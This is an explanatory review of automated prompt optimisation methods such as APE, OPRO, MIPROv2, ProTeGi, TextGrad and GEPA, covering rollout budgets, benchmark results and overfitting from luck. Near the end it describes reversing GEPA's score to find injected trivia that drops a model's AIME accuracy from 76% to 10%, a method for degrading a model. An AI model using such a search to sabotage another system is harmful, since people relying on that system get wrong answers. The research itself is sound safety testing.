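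Each test takes one rollout per question, so the definition should also include the budget. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which optimiser, given at most B rollouts, returns the prompt with the highest expected score on new questions. They count only the task model's answers to validation questions toward B. This excludes calls to the proposer and the final test, which also cost money.

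Suppose the imaginary online shop wants a better prompt for deciding whether a return falls within its 30-day period. Its search has these parts:

| Part | Purpose | The shop's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Gives the search a starting point | "Is this return in time? Answer yes or no." |
| Task model | Answers the questions | The model that will handle real returns |
| Proposer model | Writes new candidates | A stronger model |
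| Metric | Turns each reply into a score | 1 for the correct word, otherwise 0 |
| Data split | Separates writing, choosing and measuring | 20 training, 50 validation and 200 test questions |
| Budget | Limits the rollouts | 450 |

Many of the published searches use a single set of questions both to write candidates and to choose among them.

### A search in two rounds

In the first round, the proposer reads the seed and some training questions and writes four candidates. In the second, it also reads the scores so far and writes four more. The scores here are invented.

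| Round | Prompt | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Is this return in time? Answer yes or no. | 33 |
| 1 | You are a careful shop assistant. | 32 |
| 1 | Say yes only if you are certain. | 30 |
| 1 | Think step by step, then answer. | 36 |
| 1 | List both dates, then count the days. | 40 |
| 2 | List both dates and restate the policy. | 37 |
| 2 | Count the days twice and compare. | 39 |
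| 2 | Turn both dates into day numbers and subtract. | 41 |
| 2 | List both dates and count the days month by month. | 42 |

The search scores nine prompts on 50 questions each, which takes 450 rollouts. If the proposer writes one candidate per call, it adds eight calls, for a total of 458. Measuring the seed and the winner on the 200 test questions takes another 400 rollouts.

The cost of the search depends mainly on how many tokens the task model writes. At 200 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, the 450 rollouts cost 90 cents. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per question would raise the cost to $22.50.

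The top prompt scored one question higher than the second. With 50 questions, a score of 84% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the order of the top few prompts could easily be due to chance.

### APE: working backwards from examples

APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer, is the method of Zhou and colleagues. It needs no seed prompt:

1. The proposer sees a few questions with their answers and has to guess the instruction that produced them. The program samples many guesses, 50 by default.
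2. The task model tries every candidate on a small random set of training questions.
3. The program drops the low scorers, tests the others on further questions, and repeats this until only a few remain.
4. It scores those on the whole training set and returns the best.

Dropping weak candidates early saves rollouts. If the shop scored each round's four candidates on 20 questions and only the best two on the other 30, a round would take 140 rollouts instead of 200, and the whole search 330 instead of 450. But a score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so the program might drop the best candidate.

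Zhou and colleagues also tried a version in which the proposer rewords the best candidates and the program scores the new versions. The candidates improved on average for about three rounds, but the top one usually stayed the same, so they left this step out by default. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals.

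They then used APE to improve on "Let's think step by step". They collected chains that the model had written after that sentence, kept those with correct answers, and searched for an opening, starting with "Let's", that maximized the probability of those chains. The best-scoring opening begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be sure of the right answer. With the same model, it scored 82.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% for the original sentence. On GSM8K the scores were 43.0% and 40.7%.

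The improvement did not carry over to every model. On GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L, the longer sentence scored 58.8% and the original 71.8%.

### OPRO: learning from past scores

Unlike APE, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) shows its proposer how earlier prompts scored. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposer the 20 best prompts so far at each step, sorted from worst to best with their scores. They also gave it three sample questions, with a marker where the new prompt would go, and asked for a different prompt that would score as high as possible. They sampled eight new prompts per step, scored them and added them to the list, for up to 200 steps.

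For GSM8K, they scored every prompt on the same 3.5% of the training set, about 260 questions. A full run therefore takes up to about 420,000 rollouts. At the shop's 200 tokens per reply, the run would cost about $840.

The best-known result is the opening "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which the search found at step 107. The table shows the GSM8K scores for this and other openings, with PaLM 2-L as the task model.

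| Opening of the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4% |
| (nothing) | 34.0% |

The instruction to take a deep breath was probably not essential, since "Break this down." scored within about four questions of it. The fifth opening combines the ideas of the two above it but scored far below both. Accuracy can change this much between near-synonyms, so a program that tries hundreds of wordings can find one that a person would miss. For the same reason, the wording of the best prompt may not explain why it works.

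Feedback from earlier scores seems to help. When Yang and colleagues had the proposer write 50 prompts at once, none beat the seed, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8%. With feedback, the search found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, within its first six steps (at most 48 candidates), so most of the gain came early in the run.

The results were less impressive with text-bison, another Google model. The best prompts from four proposers scored between 62.7% and 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step" and 65.6% for APE's longer sentence. For both task models, the published tables list the prompts that scored highest on the test questions, which makes the search look somewhat better than it was.

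**Weaker proposers.** OPRO depends on a proposer that can use the list of scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K search with the same model as both proposer and task model.

| Model in both roles | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 32.8% | 31.2% |
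| Llama 2, 70 billion | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

They conclude that small models cannot optimise their own prompts. Size is not the whole explanation, because OPRO helped the smallest Llama model and hurt the largest the most. The search returned the same odd phrase, "The correlation is present", for both models. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama, final accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% depending on how the request to the proposer was worded, so someone still had to write a good prompt by hand. A simple precaution is to include the best known prompt among the candidates so the search can fall back on it.

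A better starting point can also make OPRO cheaper. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) started OPRO from APE-written variants of the initial prompt. This performed similarly to ordinary OPRO, which cost 18% more on average.

### EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder: mutating and recombining

Evolutionary algorithms maintain a population of solutions, make altered copies, and keep the better ones. Randomly changing the words of a prompt usually produces nonsense, so *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make the changes. It starts from a mix of human-written and generated prompts and tries two evolutionary algorithms.

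In the genetic algorithm, the program picks two parent prompts at random, choosing prompt i with probability sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N), where sᵢ is the prompt's score and N is the size of the population. A prompt that scores 80% is only a third more likely to become a parent than one that scores 60%, which keeps the population varied. The proposer combines the parents into one prompt and then alters the result. After making N new prompts, the program keeps the N highest-scoring of the 2N old and new prompts.

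The other algorithm, differential evolution, normally works on lists of numbers. It takes the difference between two solutions b and c, scales it by a factor F, and adds it to a third:

y = a + F × (b − c).

Guo and colleagues turned this into instructions for the proposer, which finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. The proposer then mixes the result with an existing prompt, and the mixture replaces that prompt if it scores higher. Leaving the shared parts alone seems to help. On a test of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, this version scored 75.6%, compared with 69.9% when the proposer could change everything.

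On 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with GPT-3.5, the genetic algorithm beat "Let's think step by step" by an average of 2.5 points and differential evolution beat it by 3.5, in a single run of each. Yang and colleagues found that both algorithms lowered GSM8K accuracy when they started from two generic prompts. They attribute this to the lack of sample questions, which would have shown the model proposing the prompts what the task was. Yang and colleagues were defending a rival method, but their explanation is plausible, and differential evolution found improvements on another task when it started from more specific prompts.

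*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolved the instructions for changing prompts. Each member of its population had two task prompts, which the model used one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." In each generation, the program paired the 50 members at random, scored them on batches of 100 training questions, and replaced the lower scorer in each pair with an altered copy of the higher scorer. It chose at random from nine kinds of alteration. Some rewrote the mutation prompt, while others wrote a new prompt from the task description alone or inferred one from a correct solution.

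A run lasted 20 to 30 generations. If every member answers 100 questions per generation, a run takes 100,000 to 150,000 rollouts, each with two calls to the model. The winning prompt, little more than the word "SOLUTION", scored 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, 3.7 points above OPRO's best. Fernando and colleagues did not match the budgets of the two methods, so the difference does not show which method searches better.

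Yang and colleagues found that showing scores to the proposer helped, but Fernando and colleagues found in early trials that the model could not interpret the scores and mostly copied prompts from the list.

### MIPROv2: instructions and examples together

These methods mainly search for instructions, but a prompt can also contain worked examples. An application may call a model several times, with a different prompt each time. For example, a program for HotpotQA may use one prompt to write search queries and another to answer from the passages those queries retrieve. The data contain only the correct final answer, so when the program gets a question wrong, it is unclear which prompt was at fault.

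Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, designed MIPRO for this case. DSPy, an open-source library, now offers it as MIPROv2. The 2024 algorithm has these steps:

1. Run the program on training questions. Whenever the final answer is right, save the input and output of every call as possible worked examples, and group them into sets.
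2. Have the proposer write several instructions for each prompt. It sees a summary of the data, a description of the program, some of the saved examples and a tip, such as to keep the instruction concise.
3. Choose one instruction and one set of examples for each prompt, and score the combination on a small random batch of questions.
4. Update a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts from past scores which choices go well together. Use it to pick the next combination, and return to step 3.
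5. At intervals, score the combination with the best average so far on the whole training set. At the end, return the best of those fully scored.

The surrogate is necessary because there are too many combinations to try. For HotpotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 30 instructions and 30 sets of examples for each of two prompts, which gives 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations. Their budget equalled 50 full passes over 500 training questions, or 25,000 runs of the program, enough for about 300 small batches. The surrogate can only choose among existing candidates, and MIPRO, unlike OPRO, does not use the scores to write better ones.

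The table gives average test scores over five runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The examples in the third column come from a simple random search.

| Task | Seed | Instructions only | Examples only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
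| Finding evidence for a claim | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples helped more than instructions on every task except the one with format rules. Those rules required lowercase for people, no punctuation for places and capitals for most other answers, and a few examples cannot show them all. On the heart disease task, a score of 26.8 is far below guessing because the question has only two possible answers, so much of the improvement probably came from answers that the program could now parse.

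*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) ran MIPROv2 with batches of 35 questions and up to four of the model's own solutions and four labelled examples per prompt. It reports that a search on a cheap model could replace one on the stronger model that would use the prompt. Every rollout would then cost less, but the prompt still needs a test on the final model. APE's sentence, for example, did worse on PaLM 2-L than the one it was meant to replace.

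### Choosing examples or rewriting instructions

In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly on BIG-Bench Hard. They paired five ways of getting an instruction with six ways of choosing three examples, and allowed each search to score 32 prompts on the validation questions. The examples required no extra human work because they were the task model's own correct answers, including the steps it had written.

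The best method for choosing examples started with eight random sets. The program kept the set with the highest validation score, made eight new sets by swapping one example at a time, and repeated this until it had tried 32 sets. The table shows average accuracy with PaLM 2. ProTeGi rewrites instructions using written criticism of the model's mistakes.

| Instruction | No examples | Random examples | Searched examples |
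|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| From OPRO | 63.0% | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| From APE | 65.0% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
| From ProTeGi | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

The model did better with the original instruction and searched examples than with any searched instruction and random examples. Combining both searches worked best. The combinations in the last column had twice the budget, but combining the searches also beat either one alone when Wan and colleagues split the same 32 trials between the two.

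Good examples may help by giving the model a procedure to copy. In tracking seven objects as people swap them, examples that showed the state after every swap raised accuracy from 38% to 86%. In recognising sarcasm, where written steps tend not to help, the search chose examples with answers but no written steps, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

Some instructions found by automated search accidentally contained examples. ProTeGi's best prompt for judging the order of adjectives included several questions copied from the validation set. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied questions alone 80.5%, and the rest of the prompt 71.0%.

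Searching for examples gained about 8 points with the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with nearly 13 with the older model. Cheng and colleagues found that examples rarely helped the newer models they tested on mathematics, but they chose examples by length or variety rather than by scoring whole sets on validation questions. In Wan and colleagues' tests, choosing examples for variety or for similarity to the question worked no better than choosing them at random. A scored set might therefore still help a current model.

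### What a small budget buys

Most of these results took thousands of rollouts, and some took hundreds of thousands. Liu and colleagues gave each of six optimisers only 250 rollouts, on seven tests with five recent open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. The starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", averaged 59.0%. MIPROv2 reached 61.0% and OPRO 61.5%. GEPA, which relies on written criticism, reached only 59.9% because it usually used up its rollouts and returned the starting prompt. Liu and colleagues' own method, BudgetAPO, reached 63.5%.

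These gains are modest, and the seed prompt they improved on told the model nothing about the task. A prompt that already states the rules and the format would leave less room for improvement. In 27% of its runs, MIPROv2 returned a prompt that scored more than a point below the seed.

With so few rollouts, scoring each prompt more precisely leaves fewer rounds for the optimiser. If σ is the standard deviation of scores on single questions, the average over s questions has a standard error of σ/√s. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, σ is about 0.48, so ten questions give a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

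BudgetAPO first runs the seed on 16 questions to estimate σ. It then picks s to bring the error close to 10 points, with at least ten questions, and scores every candidate on the same s questions. With two candidates per round, a budget of B rollouts pays for

(B − 16 − s) / (2 × s) rounds, rounded down.

A budget of 250 rollouts allows 11 rounds at 10 questions per candidate, or 4 rounds at 25. At the shop's 50 questions per candidate, it would cover only the seed and the first four candidates, leaving nothing for a second round.

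## Automated search guided by written criticism

A score measures how well a prompt did, but doesn't show what it lacks. Suppose one of the imaginary online shop's prompts judges 40 of 50 returns correctly. A proposer given only this number has little basis for choosing what to change. If it is also given the ten failures, its output may identify that the task model counted the 30 days from the order date, while the shop counts from delivery. Adding a sentence with the shop's rule to the prompt may then correct most of the errors.

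Several optimisers build on this idea. They still have to score each new version, because the criticism may be mistaken.

### How much more criticism can tell

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much faster a learner can improve when feedback comes in words. In one example, the learner must find a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The middle column shows the paper's result for how difficulty grows, and the last column gives the worst case for four steps with ten choices each.

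| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 37 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | Neither | 2 |

For example, if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the learner can make at most nine wrong choices at each of the four steps, so it must succeed within 37 attempts.

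These results depend on the feedback being right on average and the learner interpreting it correctly. Neither is guaranteed when a language model criticizes a prompt. Comparing a reply with the correct answer shows whether the reply was wrong, but the model still has to infer what in the prompt caused the error.

### ProTeGi: criticise, edit and select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi. Each round has four steps:

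1. The program runs a prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors.
2. It shows a language model the prompt and four of the errors, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. It does the same for the other errors, four at a time.
3. For each reason, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem and then writes two paraphrases of the result. Every group of four errors therefore yields 12 candidates.
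4. The program picks eight candidates at random for each prompt it started from, scores them, and keeps the best four for the next round.

Carrying several prompts forward, instead of only the best one, makes this a beam search. With four prompts and eight candidates from each, the program has to compare 32 candidates per round. To save rollouts, it tests the promising ones more. In one version, the next questions go to the candidate with the highest value of

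Q + c × √(log t / N),

where Q is its average score so far, N is the number of questions it has answered, t is the number of testing rounds so far, and c controls how much to favour prompts with few tests. Pryzant and colleagues set c to 2. After 20 rounds, a prompt that averages 80% over 40 questions has a value of 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35, and one that averages 70% over 10 questions has a value of 0.70 + 1.09 = 1.79. The program tests the second one next, because its average is less certain.

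ProTeGi was tested, mostly with GPT-3.5, on detecting hate speech, lies, sarcasm in Arabic, and attempts to make an AI system break its own rules (jailbreaks). It improved on the hand-written starting prompts by an average of 15.3%, but beat a search that only paraphrased prompts by just 3.9%, so paraphrasing alone produced most of the improvement. In a repeat with 12 runs per method, ProTeGi was five points more accurate than paraphrasing at detecting jailbreaks, and one or two points more accurate on the other tasks. Performance peaked after about three rounds of search.

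An edit can go wrong even when the criticism behind it is sensible. In one example, the starting prompt asked whether a statement was a lie, with "Yes" meaning a lie. The criticism was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible bias. The edited prompt mentioned bias, but it also made "Yes" mean that the statement was true, which reversed every label. Only scoring the new prompt would reveal the mistake.

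### TextGrad: passing criticism back through several calls

In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) proposed passing criticism backwards from the final answer in applications that call a model several times. In the simplest case, a model answers a prompt and the answer is evaluated. A model reads the evaluation and explains how the answer should change. It then reads that explanation alongside the prompt and explains how the prompt should change. Another call rewrites the prompt. In longer chains, the criticism passes from each call to the one before it.

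In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The search ran for 12 rounds, with three training questions in each, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. The table compares the results with those of the original step-by-step prompt and of a random search for up to eight worked examples.

| Test | Starting prompt | Searched examples | TextGrad |
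|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

TextGrad's prompts matched or beat the searched examples with instructions alone. The new GSM8K prompt contained instructions to restate the problem, explain each calculation and check the work. A person could have written this general advice without seeing any of the 36 training questions.

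### Why "gradient" is only an analogy

Both methods take their vocabulary from the training of neural networks. There, a gradient is a list of numbers that give the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient,

where α sets the size of the step. If the gradient is not zero and the step is small enough, the error on those examples falls. A rule of calculus, the chain rule, gives the exact gradient through any number of layers.

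Unlike a mathematical gradient, written criticism doesn't measure a rate of change. A rewrite has no defined step size, and following the advice is not guaranteed to reduce the error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the term "gradient" a metaphor.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how closely written criticism works like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. If the analogy held, training with wrong answers should produce worse prompts, but it caused no significant drop in performance on any test. Repeating the same 30 training questions ten times did not cause overfitting either. Asking for a new prompt in a single call usually worked as well as passing criticism back in stages, though the stages did better on the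 puzzles in one of two set-ups.

Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mostly produces general instructions, such as reasoning in steps or not giving up early, which do not depend on any particular answer. Their results varied a lot between runs, and they designed the tests to detect large effects, so wrong answers may still do some harm. Leaving the answers out did make the prompts worse on the puzzles when the search accepted every rewrite without a validation test.

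One of the best prompts found for the puzzles contained a false statement. It said that every puzzle has a definite answer, although the correct answer is sometimes "unknown". The statement came from a critic model's mistaken claim that one puzzle had a definite answer. It still raised the score, because the task model had been answering "unknown" too often. On a set of puzzles where "unknown" is more often correct, the same prompt could do worse than the original. Reading the winning prompt is therefore necessary even when its score is high, because the score doesn't reveal this kind of error.

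### GEPA step by step

Criticism is more useful than a score only if it contains specific information about the task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimiser that collects such information. The user supplies a feedback function that returns a score and a written explanation. For a programming task, the explanation can be a compiler error message. For HotpotQA, it lists the relevant articles the system has not yet found.

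GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can improve an application with one prompt or several. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Split the available questions into a feedback set, which the model may read, and a selection set, which the program uses only for scoring.
2. Start a pool that contains only the seed, and score the seed on every selection question.
3. Choose a candidate from the pool. If it has several prompts, take the next one in turn.
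4. Run the candidate on a minibatch, a small random sample from the feedback set. Record the trace of each run, including the model's reasoning, any searches or other tool calls, the score and the written feedback.
5. Have a language model reflect on the traces, work out which successes and failures the prompt caused, and write a new version.
6. Run the new version on the same minibatch. Discard it if its average score is no higher than before.
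7. If the score has risen, add the new version to the pool and score it on every selection question.
8. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out. Then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The request for reflection instructs the model to put specialised facts about the task into the new prompt, since the task model may not have them later. On HotpotQA, the seed prompt for the second search was a single line naming the input and output fields, which GEPA expanded into a page of instructions. One instruction is that if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region.

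The minibatches in the experiments had only three questions, so the test in step 6 is unreliable. If the old and new prompts each answer correctly half the time, independently of each other, the new one still scores higher on three questions about 34% of the time. If the new prompt is right 70% of the time and the old one half the time, the new one fails the test about 46% of the time. The full scoring in step 7 usually catches a prompt that passed by luck, but GEPA does not retest a good prompt that it has discarded.

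Scoring on the selection set also takes most of the budget. A rejected candidate takes six rollouts, while an accepted one takes 306 if the selection set has 300 questions, as on HotpotQA. Qwen3 8B's search on HotpotQA used 6,871 rollouts and 64 rewrite requests. Testing those rewrites on minibatches takes about 384 rollouts, which leaves enough for about 21 full scorings, including the seed's. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that use 20 full scorings where its GEPA runs use 30. Between them, these variants led on seven of ten combinations of model and test.

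### Choosing which prompt to improve

A search that always improves the best prompt can get stuck on one approach. GEPA also keeps prompts that do well on questions where the overall leader fails. Suppose the shop has three prompts and four selection questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | Same month | Two months | Leap year | Late delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
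| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

For each question, GEPA first lists the prompts with the highest score: A and C for the first two questions, A for the leap year, and B for the late delivery. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as high on every question and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so C is removed. The remaining prompts, A and B, form a Pareto frontier.

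GEPA then picks one prompt at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which it is among the best. A leads on three questions and B on one, so A has a 75% chance and B a 25% chance. A search that rewrote the prompt with the best average would choose A every time. A beam of two would keep A and C and lose B, the only prompt that deals with late deliveries. If GEPA picks B, the next rewrite might add a way to count days and produce a prompt that answers all four questions.

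Under this rule, a poor prompt stays on the frontier if it gets one hard question right by luck. This could happen often when answers vary from run to run and there are hundreds of selection questions.

### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning and with MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples together. They used HotpotQA, the 2025 AIME, and four other tests. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise rules, HoVer requires finding the articles needed to check a claim, and LiveBench-Math contains mathematics questions. In PUPA, the model must get help from an outside model without revealing a user's personal details.

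These are the scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Test | Seed | Reinforcement learning | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
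| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, they compared GEPA with TextGrad as well. The last column is for prompts that GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B.

| Test | Seed | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA's Qwen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 | 62.33 | 69.00 | 65.67 | 65.67 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.15 | 48.64 | 52.72 | 55.95 | 49.83 |
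| HoVer | 46.33 | 48.33 | 47.67 | 51.67 | 56.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 83.37 | 85.68 | 94.47 | 96.46 | 90.05 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 | 59.33 | 52.67 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 61.84 | 63.84 | 64.13 | 64.13 | 59.31 |
| Average | 53.03 | 58.67 | 59.14 | 65.22 | 66.36 | 62.03 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every test with both models, using nearly equal budgets. Its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter because they contained no worked examples. GEPA's runs without merging on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

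The AIME results are the least certain because the test has only 30 problems. Each model answered every problem five times, so reinforcement learning's lead of 38% to 32% amounts to nine more correct answers out of 150, equivalent to about two problems. GEPA's ten-point gain with GPT-4.1 Mini is equivalent to three problems.

The merging step takes two candidates that descend from the same earlier one but have improvements to different prompts in the application, and combines the improved prompts from each. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about a point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two, and on IFBench it left Qwen3 8B's score well below the seed's. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges for the drop, since they used the same settings for both models. Merging could not change the two mathematics results, because those applications had only one prompt.

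### How fair is the comparison with reinforcement learning?

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. It used 24,000 rollouts per test, while GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051.

The paper reports that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the search continued to 3,593 rollouts, because there was no way to know at 678 that it would find nothing better. The whole run used about 7 times fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, and across the six tests that ratio ranged from about 3 to 13. GEPA also gained least on IFBench, where it improved on the seed prompt by 1.71 points, or five questions out of 294. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on the feedback set to find its best prompts, but a user has to run the selection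 rollouts too.

The main experiments also used a restricted form of reinforcement learning that trained small low-rank matrices added to the model and left the original weights unchanged, which requires fewer computing resources. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests that this restriction may not matter much, because reinforcement learning of this kind extracts only about one bit of information per attempt and so needs few trainable weights. Agrawal and colleagues also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap, but they did not check this on the other five tests. On HotpotQA, 24,000 rollouts raised the score by only one point, so better training settings might have narrowed GEPA's lead there.

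### What the selection rule adds, and whether the prompts transfer

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's selection rule by replacing it and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. On four of the tests, Qwen3 8B averaged 48.84 with the seed prompt. The average rose to 54.89 when the search always improved the best prompt, to 53.95 with a beam search of width four, and to 61.28 with GEPA's own rule. About half of the improvement therefore depended on which prompts the search chose to rewrite. On IFBench, always improving the best prompt ended at 30.44, below the seed's 36.90. The published results don't include margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

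Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.00 points. MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised it by 5.64 and 6.11 points, even though they ran their searches on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA's gain on HotpotQA alone was 27.67 points. Without that benchmark, its average gain was still 5.3 points, compared with 2.8 for MIPROv2 and 2.5 for TextGrad. Rules about the task, such as what to search for next, probably transfer better than a phrase that happens to suit one model, such as APE's longer sentence. Later work has tested GEPA on other set-ups, including two locally run reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

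The same search can find prompts that make a model worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for harmful additions that left the task unchanged. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

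## Testing a searched prompt before relying on it

An optimiser returns the prompt that scored highest on its validation questions. That score is usually higher than the prompt would get on new questions, partly because of luck. The prompt may also break a requirement that the score doesn't measure, contain answers copied from the training questions, or gain points from a flaw in the scoring. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from small studies published in 2026.

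### How large a gain luck can produce

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each one on a separate random sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt's score will be on average about 6 points above its true accuracy. The table shows the expected overestimate, in points, for other searches.

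| Prompts tried | 50 questions each | 200 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Optimisers usually score their candidates on the same questions, which reduces the error. An unusually easy set of questions then raises every score without changing the order, so one prompt can score higher than another only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two prompts were each 70% accurate and their results were unrelated, exactly one would be right on 42% of the questions. If exactly one is right on only 10.5% of the questions, the expected error is half as large, or about 3 points.

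Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the effect on real searches. On a test of toxic-comment detection, they compared a starting prompt with 25 prompts from optimisers such as APE, ProTeGi and GEPA, and with 11 one-line edits. They divided the comments into eight groups and scored each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group, weighting toxic and harmless comments equally. The best of the 36 alternatives scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt.

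To estimate the gain from luck alone, they drew 4,000 new samples from the test comments and used each sample for every prompt, which preserved the effect of testing all the prompts on the same comments. They also subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The best of the 36 prompts still gained 2.7 points on average, so the observed gain of 1.9 points is no evidence of improvement. On a test of spotting contradictions between sentences, the best prompt's gain is probably real, because it was 3.8 points and luck alone would give 1.4.

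Luck affects a worst-group score more than overall accuracy because each group contains only part of the test. For accuracy on all 3,584 comments, the best of the 36 prompts would gain about 0.8 points by luck. If each prompt had been tested on a separate sample of that size, the gain would be roughly 1.5 points, so using the same comments for every prompt cut this error by about half. The models in this study could write at most 16 tokens, so its results apply to prompts that ask for direct answers.

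### Whether validation gains last

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compares validation gains with results on new questions. It covers GEPA and SkillOpt, which keeps the prompt fixed and edits a skill, a separate document of advice given to the model with the prompt. Both methods started from one-line instructions. The tests used 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 MATH-500 questions, none of which were used in the searches. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a reasoning model. GEPA's figures are combined scores that also count format and completed replies.

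| Search | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
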